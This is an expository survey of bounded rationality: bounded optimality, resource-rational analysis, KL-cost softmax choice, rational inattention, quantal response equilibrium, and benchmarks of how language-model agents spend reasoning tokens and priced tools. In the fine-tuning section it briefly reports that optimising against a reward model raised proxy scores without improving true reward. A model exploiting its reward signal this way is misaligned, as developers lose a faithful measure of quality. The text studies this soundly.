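| Fast, then slow | 0.5 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% | 66% |

In the last row, the fast answer is ready after 1 second and the slow one after 6, so the machine uses the fast answer if the letter arrives between those times.

Russell and Subramanian used dynamic programming to find the best sequence. In their simulation, the machine could choose from 40 networks. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

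The exact best program may change with every small improvement to the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, which ignores constant factors in speed, as complexity theory does. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l′* and every *n* above *n*₀,

V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V\*(*l′*, *M*, *n*).

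Here V\* is a program's utility in its worst environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the machine *M* running *k* times as fast. The program can match any rival if it runs on the faster machine, and the necessary speed-up *k* does not grow with *n*.

Under this standard, a designer can handle an unknown deadline by chaining together the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. If the deadline falls just after 4 seconds, the chain has to finish the 8-second program to be sure of matching the best program for that deadline. The first four programs take 15 seconds in total, but only 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same factor of four is enough for later deadlines, because each program in the chain takes twice as long as the one before.

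### When a different goal works better

The best program for a limited machine may optimize for something other than its designer's goal. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) demonstrates this with a simulated bird that hunts for worms. The bird lives on a 3×3 grid, with walls that divide it into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

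The bird can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position it must plan 8 steps ahead to include eating the worm. If the worm is out of range, every action looks equally good to a bird that cares only about eating, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues gave other birds a reward that also favoured novelty:

reward = *β*₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *β*₂ × (1 − 1/*c*),

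where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term leads the bird to explore systematically. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ that produced the most worms, then compared the result with the designer's own reward over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

The altered reward made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan ignores it, or from depth 8 upwards, where the designer's reward already led to optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the bird got substantially more worms with the altered reward. At some of those depths, the altered reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

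In a second experiment, the bird could plan without a depth limit, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location or remember where it had already looked. With the designer's reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167. With the altered reward, it ate one every 13 steps, compared with one every 9 for an agent that remembered its search and planned using its beliefs about where the worm was. The best weights for the altered reward were 0.15 for eating and 0.99 for novelty. An observer who treated the bird as a rational agent would correctly conclude that it valued novelty more than food, though its designer did not.

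Sorg and colleagues conjecture that even the best altered reward has no advantage over the original when an agent has no limits. A designer who improves an agent's planning may therefore also need to change its reward.

### Resource-rational analysis and simple heuristics

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned bounded optimality into resource-rational analysis, a method for explaining human thought. A researcher using this method describes the problem a person faces, the mental procedures the person could use, and the time and effort each procedure takes. The researcher then derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against time and effort, and compares its results with what people do. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

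The method can predict the direction of an error. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by adjusting a number at hand that is 64 too low, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. They lose 1 point for each unit of error in the final estimate and 3 points for each adjustment. The first four adjustments remove 32, 16, 8 and 4 units of error, so each is worth making. A fifth would remove only 2, so it is best to stop while the estimate is still 4 too low. The analysis predicts that estimates stay too close to the starting number, a bias psychologists call anchoring, and that the bias shrinks when the penalty for thinking falls. If the penalty were 1.5 points per adjustment, the fifth would be worthwhile and the error would fall to 2.

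The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues reject the idea that people optimize this way, because balancing accuracy against the effort of thinking requires even more knowledge and computation than ignoring that effort. They argue that people use "fast and frugal" heuristics, simple rules that exploit regularities in their surroundings. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, a person can check a few cues in order of reliability, such as whether either city is a capital, and decide by the first cue that distinguishes them. Das reports that in a simulated contest by Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, a satisficing rule matched or outperformed more sophisticated statistical methods.

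A rule that ignores information can outperform statistical methods when they have too little data to weigh every cue correctly. Das replies that a heuristic that reliably beats a sophisticated method must either be a better method of inference for that environment or have better information about it built in. In either case, a designer looking for the bounded-optimal program should install the heuristic. Das also objects that the heuristics school offers no clear way to tell which of two rules is better, or which rules an agent with many different tasks should have.

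The two schools can agree on which program an agent should run, but they disagree about whether the agent itself weighs the resources that thinking uses. The difference matters when conditions change. An agent that weighs these resources will think longer when more is at stake or when each step of thinking uses fewer of them, while an agent with a fixed rule won't adjust.

### Finding the program and fixing the costs

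Bounded optimality requires the designer, rather than the agent, to solve the optimization problem, which can still be intractable. Das points out that finding the best program, or proving that a given program is best, will be extremely hard for any reasonably complex task. Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for their mail sorter because they considered only fixed sequences of ready-made networks. Even in that case, they report, John Binder proved that the program-builder may need exponentially many queries if it can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at one time after another. Finding the true optimum was also intractable for Sorg and colleagues, so they compared conventional agents with approximately optimized ones.

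One can defend the shift by noting that the designer searches once, while the agent decides many times. But the result depends on the designer's forecast of the problems the agent will meet, and a program that is optimal for a wrong forecast may do badly. Das suggests a more modest standard of using the best known program and testing it on problems that are as realistic as possible. Such a program might still be far from optimal.

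A second objection is that a theorist who can choose the costs freely can make any behaviour look optimal. If an agent always takes the first option on a list, the theorist can assume that examining the second would cost more than the agent could gain from it. The theorist can do the same for any program by assigning it no cost and all its rivals a high cost. The claim that an agent uses its resources optimally is therefore testable only if something other than its behaviour determines the costs.

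For people, this is difficult. According to Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, cognitive scientists don't agree on what the limits of human thought are or why they exist. The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet people can't follow two conversations at once. One explanation is that both conversations need the same neural resources, and that sharing resources between tasks makes learning faster. If so, the limit results from a trade-off between learning quickly and doing several things at once. Practice can also change a person's limits, so a theorist can't treat them as fixed.

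The approach is easier to test on machines than on people because designers can measure a computer's memory and speed directly, and many AI agents work under explicit prices.

### How language-model agents ration thinking and tools

Language models reason by writing tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes time and costs money. An agent that took both into account would stop once further reasoning was unlikely to improve its answer.

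Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, tested this in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's reasoning on questions in mathematics, science and programming, cut it off at successive points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below the peak. The most redundant reasoning was not the most harmful:

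| Questions | Tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (school and competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

These figures probably overstate how much a model could save, because the researchers located each peak in hindsight. By luck alone, a model that was right 70% of the time throughout would almost always get at least 14 of 16 answers right at one or more of 30 cut-off points, so some of the apparent loss may be noise. Still, most of the later steps left measured accuracy unchanged, so they used computation without visible benefit.

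More reasoning also does not enable agents to solve tasks that are too hard for them. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) reports that an agent running the small model Phi-4-reasoning reached its token limit on 164 of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and solved only 19 of those 164. On mathematics problems that rarely required outside information, agents still made an average of 0.39 tool calls per problem.

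For tool calls, researchers can measure the value of a call directly by running the same question with and without the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, did this for seven models. In one test, models wrote descriptions of 500 people, places and other things, with web search available:

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
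|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the items, close to the 39% that would have been optimal in hindsight, but it often searched on the wrong items and gained nothing overall. No real agent could reach the hindsight score, because that requires seeing both outcomes before choosing. Mistral's model never searched, although always searching would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

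A comparison like this can show that an agent is not bounded-optimal even if nobody knows the best program, because it only requires finding one better program that runs on the same machine with an acceptable amount of computation. In a more refined example, the researchers trained a small classifier on each open model's internal activations to predict which questions the model would answer badly without help. When searches were limited to 40% of the items, Qwen-3-30B-IT scored 0.78 if the classifier assigned them and 0.74 if the model's own requests were granted first come, first served. The classifier did not help in every case, but its overall success suggests that the models' activations contain information about when help is needed, which their search requests do not fully reflect.

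Agents also misjudge how much a task will cost. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task, such as repairing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model and, at every turn, asked it either to give a range for the remaining cost or to call the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, so the deviation is systematic. On runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of answers still gave a cost range when 60% of the budget was gone, instead of calling the task impossible.

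Stopping a run when the model called the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is an improvement depends on the price of tokens and the value of a success. The correlation between task performance and the quality of the estimates was only about 0.35. *AllocBench* (2026) found a similar gap in frontier models, which could divide a budget well in an abstract exercise but not when they had to decide which reusable tools were worth building. Training on the abstract exercise could fail to carry over to those decisions.

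*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents respond to prices. Each of its 304 tasks states a budget and a price for each action. Searching local documents costs 18 units, reading one costs 22, a web search costs 70, and a "deep research" tool costs 260. A correct answer within the budget is worth R − λ*C* and a wrong one −λ*C*, where R is the reward for being right, *C* is the total cost, and λ is the weight on cost. Exceeding the budget counts as a failure. Some tasks require the expensive tool, some need only a cheap search, and some have no answer, in which case the agent should stop.

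Of the three models given the priced tools, Sonnet succeeded on 24.0% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4% and GPT-5.4 on 3.9%. GPT-5.4 spent the least per task, 97 units on average, but about 2,500 units per success, compared with roughly 860 for Sonnet. On one task that required deep research, GPT-5.4 spent 228 of its 480 units on local and web searches and then gave up. Gemini made the opposite mistake, exceeding the budget on 99% of the tasks that a cheap search could solve.

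Overall success rates can hide such habits. A script that had access to the correct answers and always used the expensive option succeeded on 76% of all tasks but on only 12% of those that rewarded restraint. The benchmark therefore divides tasks into two groups, one built around decisions to upgrade and the other around restraint, and also reports each agent's success rate on the group where it did worse. None of the three models scored above 7.3% on this measure. Four other agents did better, but their interface did not record the same prices, so their results show little about how they weigh costs.

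The researchers then changed the budget while keeping the tasks the same. On 115 tasks that required deep research, the successful route cost about 322 units. An agent that weighed costs and recognized that the cheap evidence was insufficient should have switched to this route once it could afford it:

| Budget | GPT-5.4's use of deep research |
|---|---|
| 202 | 0 of 115 tasks |
| 370 | 1 of 115 tasks |
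| 644 | 3 of 115 tasks |

Gemini did respond to a larger budget, but by using deep research where it wasn't needed. On 72 tasks that a search using few units could solve, its use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of the tasks when the budget went from 90 to 480 units.

These results cover one run per task and budget, and other instructions might produce different behaviour. They fit fixed habits better than a careful weighing of costs, but GPT-5.4 may still have weighed the costs and wrongly estimated that deep research would add nothing. A larger budget would not correct that error.

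## Models that put a price on information

Every action in the benchmark with priced tools had a stated price, so the benchmark could show whether agents respond to costs. Most thinking has no stated price, so a theorist has to set one. In one group of models, this price is based on information theory, the mathematics of measuring uncertainty. The agent incurs a penalty that grows as its choices move further from those it would have made without thinking.

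### Paying to leave a default

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derived such a model from axioms, and Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a fuller account. The agent starts with a default distribution *q*, the probability of each action before any deliberation. The default may reflect habit or past experience of which actions tend to be good. Deliberation replaces it with a new distribution *p*, which maximizes

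Σ *p*(*a*) × U(*a*) − (1/*β*) × D(*p* ‖ *q*).

Here *β* is the precision and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p* from *q*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) × log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)).

The logarithm is natural. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the divergence in terms of surprise. If the surprise of an event with probability *s* is −log *s*, the divergence is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects *q* when the actions come from *p*. An agent that keeps to its default has a divergence of zero. If the default gives each of three actions a probability of 1/3 and the agent always takes the same one, its divergence is log 3, or about 1.10.

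Ortega and colleagues justify the logarithm with a model of search. Suppose the agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. If the set contains one option in eight, this takes eight draws on average. The agent can also search in two stages, narrowing the options to half and then to a quarter of that half. The total cost should be the sum of the costs of the two stages, even though the fractions multiply. If the cost also rises smoothly as the target set shrinks, it must be proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

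To find the best *p*, consider a small increase in the probability of one action. It changes the objective at the rate

U(*a*) − (1/*β*) × (log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) + 1).

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some probability to an action with a higher rate. So log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) equals *β* × U(*a*) plus a constant, which gives

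*p*(*a*) = *q*(*a*) × exp(*β* × U(*a*)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the default is uniform, *q* cancels out. The result is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its utility.

Take three actions with utilities 10, 9 and 0 and a uniform default. At precision 1, the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0. At precision 0.1, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The table compares softmax choice with two simpler rules, subtracting the cost of information from the expected utility:

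| Rule | Precision 1 | Precision 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the default | 6.33 − 0 = 6.33 | 6.33 − 0 = 6.33 |
| Softmax choice | 9.73 − 0.52 = 9.21 | 7.98 − 0.76 = 7.22 |
| Always take the best action | 10 − 1.10 = 8.90 | 10 − 10.99 = −0.99 |

At precision 1, always taking the best action would add 0.27 to the expected utility but 0.58 to the cost.

The default matters most when precision is low. If habit gives the worst action a default probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the agent takes the worst action 61% of the time at precision 0.1, but 0.03% of the time at precision 1. At any finite precision, the agent never takes an action whose default probability is zero.

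*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) uses the formula to model a person who reviews an AI assistant's suggestions. The person's default leans further towards rejection for larger changes, because they are harder to check. At precision 1, the probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + exp(burden − gain)). A small edit with a gain of 4 and a burden of 2 has an 88% chance of acceptance, while a rewrite with a gain of 5 and a burden of 7 has a 12% chance. In simulations where checking was the main difficulty, an assistant that accounted for this burden did better than assistants that ignored it.

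An agent can make softmax choices without calculating Z. It draws an action from its default distribution and accepts it with probability exp(*β* × (U(*a*) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example at precision 1, it always accepts the best action when it draws it, accepts the second-best 37% of the time and almost never accepts the worst, so it needs about 2.2 draws on average. Ortega and colleagues describe this procedure as a randomized form of satisficing, with U\* as the aspiration level.

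The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. By their formula, the agent needs about 19 draws at precision 10 and 39 at precision 20, and a billion options with the same spread would need no more draws. But the agent must know U\* or an upper limit for it.

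This procedure is also meant to avoid an infinite regress, in which deciding whether more thinking is worth the resources itself takes resources, and so on. The agent doesn't make that calculation, but simply samples until it accepts something or runs out of resources. Only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and information.

### Paying to learn about the options

Economists have a similar model called rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in papers from 1998 and 2003. The agent doesn't know what its options are worth. It can ask any questions before choosing, but it loses *λ* in utility for each unit of uncertainty they remove. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, −Σ P log P, so a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers removes log 2, or about 0.69 units. Economists estimate *λ* from people's choices, as in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete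 Choice Model* (2026).

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that when the options' true values are *v*, the agent picks option *i* with probability

P(*i* | *v*) = P⁰(*i*) × exp(*v*(*i*)/*λ*) / Z,

where P⁰(*i*) is the probability that it picks *i* on average, over all the values it considers possible. This is the earlier formula with a precision of 1/*λ*, except that nobody supplies the default. The agent's average behaviour plays that role, and it depends on the agent's beliefs and on the cost of information. If the options look alike in advance, P⁰ is uniform and the formula reduces to softmax choice.

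In the earlier example, option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 16 or 2 with equal chance. If *λ* is 4, finding out exactly what B is worth costs 2.77 and gives an average payoff of 13, which leaves 10.23. The agent does better with a less reliable answer that costs less. With the best such answer, it takes B 78% of the time when B is worth 16 and 9% of the time when B is worth 2. The average payoff is then 11.95 and the information costs 1.05, which leaves 10.90.

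If *λ* is above about 24, no question is worth asking and the agent always takes A. B's P⁰ is then zero, so the agent never chooses B, even when it is worth 16. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) notes that the agent in effect considers only some of its options, whereas softmax choice with a uniform default gives every option some chance of being chosen.

Mistakes also have different causes in the two models. In the model of Ortega and colleagues, an agent may choose badly even when it has all the facts, because it cannot fully process them. A rationally inattentive agent still follows the rational-agent rule in its final choice, always taking the best action given what it has learned. Its mistakes come from information it chose not to acquire.

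In both models, doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling the precision, so the agent chooses more carefully when more is at stake. Sims's 2003 version gives the agent a fixed capacity for information instead of a price, so the agent can't take in more information when the stakes rise.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Developers of language models solve the same optimization problem when they fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further for a particular purpose. In a common method, a reward model scores texts by how much people are likely to prefer them, and the developers train the language model to earn high scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only to maximize reward should end up producing the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers therefore subtract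 a penalty for drifting from the original model *π*₀ and maximize

E[*r*(*x*)] − *w* × D(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for text *x*, *π* is the tuned model and *w* is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

*π*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*w*) / Z.

Whole texts take the place of actions, the original model is the default, and the precision is 1/*w*. Suppose the original model can answer a complaint in three ways:

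| Answer | Reward | Original model | Tuned, *w* = 1 | Tuned, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Neutral | 1 | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Kind | 3 | 1% | 11% | 54% |

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

If training reaches this solution, two texts with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. A habit that doesn't change the reward, such as a preference for the first option on a list, would therefore survive fine-tuning. Texts that the original model almost never produced remain rare unless their reward is large compared with *w*.

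Developers penalize the model for departing from its old behaviour only during training, so the formula does not imply that the tuned model limits its own computation. The "utility" in the formula is a score for a text, and an agent's high-scoring text may lead to a bad result, so the formula also does not make the model a softmax chooser over outcomes in the world. In practice, training only approximates the formula's solution, which the network may be unable to represent exactly.

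In practice, the penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared using the penalty with stopping training once the model had drifted a certain distance. For the same drift, the penalty produced higher scores from the reward model than stopping early did, but no improvement in the true reward.

Softmax also appears in the last step of text generation, whether or not the model has been fine-tuned. The model gives every possible next token a score, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). The operator sets the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that a model answering with a single letter therefore follows a softmax rule exactly, with the scores as utilities. But setting the temperature to zero makes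 the model pick the highest-scoring answer every time without any extra computation, so the precision of this last step doesn't measure the model's computational limits.

### Copies of an option

Under softmax choice with a uniform default, the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, has implausible consequences when some options are duplicates. In the example at precision 1, adding a copy of the best option changes the probabilities to 0.42 for each copy, 0.16 for the second-best option and almost 0 for the worst. The chance of getting 10 rises from 0.73 to 0.84, although the agent has gained no new opportunity. Duplicates can also make the agent's choices worse. At precision 0.1, an agent facing 100 copies of the worst option picks one of them 95% of the time.

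The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. In the usual version, a traveller who is indifferent between a train and a red bus takes each half the time. When a blue bus becomes available, softmax choice gives each of the three a probability of one third, although the traveller doesn't care about the colour and should still take the train half the time.

Ortega and colleagues can reply that the uniform default causes the problem. In their model, an option's total probability stays the same if its default probability is divided among its copies. With defaults of 1/6 for each copy of the best option and 1/3 for each of the others, the agent picks each copy with probability 0.37, so the total is still 0.73. But whoever sets the default must first recognize the copies, and the theory doesn't include a method for doing so.

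Rational inattention goes further by deriving the default from the agent's beliefs. Matějka and McKay proved that an agent who knows two options always have the same value treats them as one option. The result extends to options that are only similar. Suppose a train is worth 1/2 and each of two buses is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance. If the buses are always equally good, the agent takes a bus half the time. If exactly one bus is good each time, the agent never takes the train.

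Adding an option can make an agent more likely to choose an existing one, which is impossible under softmax choice with fixed utilities. For example, an agent may always take a safe option because checking the alternative isn't worthwhile. If a third option appears that is excellent in some conditions and terrible in others, finding out which conditions hold may become worthwhile. The agent then sometimes learns that the alternative it used to ignore is best, and chooses it.

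The number of copies of an option may still matter to an agent that has trouble telling options apart. In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, Engh (2025) shows that if identifying options is costly, choices shift towards characteristics that many options share.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested how an AI system treats near-copies. The system, Jev, receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. In one task it had to identify what a bank customer was asking for. The researchers first offered the right answer and its strongest rival, then added a paraphrase of the rival. On the questions where both original answers were plausible, the average probabilities were:

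| | Right answer | Rival | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.34 | – |
| After, if softmax with a uniform default | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After, if the paraphrase counts as the same option | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| After, as measured | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The right answer lost almost no probability, but Jev didn't treat the two wordings as equivalent. Adding one unrelated option also changed the odds between the original two, typically by a factor of about 1.2, beyond Jev's random variation. The added option received at most 0.1% of the probability. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the task, the factor was about 2.8.

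A second system, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and behaved almost as softmax choice predicts. Its odds were therefore stable, but it was not more accurate on long lists. When the list grew from 2 to 255 options, its accuracy on a set of these contested questions fell from 75% to 58%, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%.

Buchanan and Foster found similar instability in twelve language models that chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, but adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. So although the last step is a softmax rule, the utilities it uses depend on which options are offered.

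If the default in the divergence model can be chosen freely, the model can fit any behaviour, because one can assume that all options have equal utility and that the default equals the observed choice probabilities. A freely chosen cost of thinking has the same problem. One could therefore defend the model by saying that the default changes with the list, but only if something limits how it can change.

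Tests of how agents gather information are rarer. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) used a task in which agents must choose how to gather information before deciding. A resource-rational model had predicted human behaviour in this task, including the effect of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The language-model agents differed from the human pattern substantially and unpredictably.

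### Information cost and computing cost

Two decisions can require the same amount of information but very different amounts of computation. Assigning 20 jobs to 20 robots and finding the shortest tour of 20 sites both involve choosing from the same number of candidates, so with a uniform default each choice has a divergence of about 42 nats. Yet finding the tour takes far more computing steps, and the gap widens as the problems grow.

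Rational inattention also does not account for the effort of working out the consequences of known facts. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows a 600-digit number has no uncertainty about its prime factors, so in the model the agent knows them without any computation, although in reality computing them may be infeasible. A signal can also be short and easy to receive but intractable to interpret, as Liu showed even for tests with only two possible signals. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how limits on information relate to limits on time and memory.

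Information cost is most closely related to computation when an agent searches blindly, because the logarithm of the number of draws then determines the information cost. For language models, *ARES* (2025) shows that limiting a model's divergence from its original version also limits how much longer its reasoning can become on average. This link is only partial, because a model that keeps to its default behavior has an information cost of zero even if that default is to write thousands of tokens.

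Defenders also argue that the divergence can summarize deliberation without describing every step. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) models deliberation as a series of small computations that each reduce uncertainty, and treats the divergence as one of several possible cost functions. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) cites proofs that some models of gradual evidence-gathering predict the same choices as rational inattention, given a suitable cost function.

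The cost function can make a large difference. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, considers a family of costs of the form

D*f*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *q*(*a*) × *f*(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)),

where *f* is a convex function. If *f*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)² and the default is fixed, an action's probability rises in a straight line with its utility, and poor actions drop to exactly zero. For utilities 10, 9 and 0 at precision 1, a uniform default leads to probabilities of 0.58, 0.42 and 0. Changing the cost function doesn't remove the problem of duplicates, however. If the default stays uniform, copying the best action raises its total probability from 0.58 to 0.75.

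Ortega also proposes a way to measure the information cost from behaviour. The experimenter multiplies all the agent's utilities by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1, and scores its choices by the original utilities. In the first example at precision 1, the agent's average score over all these factors is 9.21, and its score when the factor reaches 1 is 9.73. The difference, 0.52, equals the information cost in the table. Ortega tried the method on small learning systems, including a neural network with 32 hidden units.

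The method assumes that changing the stakes alters only how strongly the agent responds, not the rule it follows. This assumption is harder to ensure for a language-model agent that learns the stakes from its prompt, because rewording the prompt may itself change the agent's choices.

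## Models of noisy and shallow reasoning in games

The softmax model in the previous section assumes that each action has a fixed utility. In a game, an action's utility depends on what the other players do, including their mistakes. Game theorists relax Nash equilibrium in two main ways to account for these mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) lets players choose noisily but assumes that they correctly predict each other's choice probabilities. Level-k models drop that assumption and have each player reason only a few steps about what the others will do.

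### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced QRE in 1995. In its usual form, logit QRE, player *i* takes action *a* with probability

σ*ᵢ*(*a*) = exp(*β* × EU*ᵢ*(*a*, σ₋*ᵢ*)) / Z,

where *β* and Z are as in the softmax formula and σ₋*ᵢ* stands for the other players' choice probabilities. Every player has such an equation, and each equation contains the other players' probabilities, so all of them must hold at once.

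Matching pennies shows what this changes. Two players each pick a side. Row wants to match, Column wants to mismatch, and in this version one of the matches is worth far more to Row than the other:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 9, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 1 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top and *q* the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects a payoff of 9*q* from Top and 1 − *q* from Bottom. Column expects 1 − *p* from Left and *p* from Right. In the Nash equilibrium each player is indifferent between their two actions, so *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.5. Changing the size of Row's large prize changes how often Column plays Left, but Row still plays Top half the time.

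The logit QRE equations are

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (10*q* − 1)))

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (1 − 2*p*))).

At precision 1, we can solve the two equations by starting from a guess and applying them repeatedly. If *p* is 0.5, the second equation gives *q* = 0.5, and the first then gives *p* = 0.98. With this new *p*, the second equation gives *q* = 0.28, which brings *p* down to 0.85. The swings get smaller each time, and the values settle at *p* = 0.89 and *q* = 0.31.

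Row now strongly favours the action with the large prize. Column does best by playing Right, but it has only 1 to gain, so at this precision it still plays Left almost a third of the time. Those mistakes are frequent enough to make Top the better choice for Row. The solution changes with precision as follows:

| Precision | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
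| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

As precision rises, Row first moves away from the Nash equilibrium and then returns to it. An observer who sees only that Row plays Top about 60% of the time can't tell whether Row is very careless or careful, but could if they also saw Column's choices.

At high precision, a QRE is at least as hard to find as an approximate Nash equilibrium. When a player has *N* actions, softmax choice with precision *β* loses at most (log *N*)/*β* in expected utility relative to the best action. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, players with 1,000 actions each and a precision of 70 are within 0.1 of the expected utility of their best replies, so their QRE is also an approximate Nash equilibrium. Rubinstein's lower bound on the time needed to find approximate equilibria therefore applies to QRE at high enough precision. The model allows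 players to err when they choose an action, but it assumes that they have already solved the joint problem of predicting one another's choice probabilities.

One defence of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is that players might reach it by learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes QRE as the fixed point of self-play between agents that use softmax choice with fixed precision, which is how many programs with several learning agents work. If such agents converge, they converge to a QRE, but in some games they may keep cycling instead.

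### What QRE rules out

In the general form of QRE, each player adds a random error to the utility of every action and takes the action with the highest total. Logit QRE results if the errors are independent and all follow one particular distribution, but the general form allows many others. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that, with a suitable error distribution, QRE can reproduce any pattern of choices in any game described by a payoff table, so the general form makes no testable predictions about such games.

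Requiring the errors to average zero does not prevent the player from choosing the worse action most of the time. Suppose Top is worth 1 more than Bottom, and the error in Top's favour is −1.5 with 80% probability and +6 with 20% probability. The average error is zero, but the player chooses Bottom 80% of the time.

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey answered by restricting how players may respond instead of specifying the errors. In their regular QRE, a player must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and choose an action more often when its expected utility rises. In the matching pennies game above, these conditions require Row to play Top at least half the time and Column to play Left between 10% and 50% of the time. They rule out four fifths of all possible combinations, so data can contradict the theory, but the remaining region is still large.

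Logit QRE is much stricter, because each value of the precision parameter gives one prediction in this game. Researchers can also estimate precision in one set of games and use it to predict behaviour in others, but this test is meaningful only if precision is a property of the player rather than the game.

### Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies

In the game "guess two thirds of the average", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but first guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's original experiments clustered near 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

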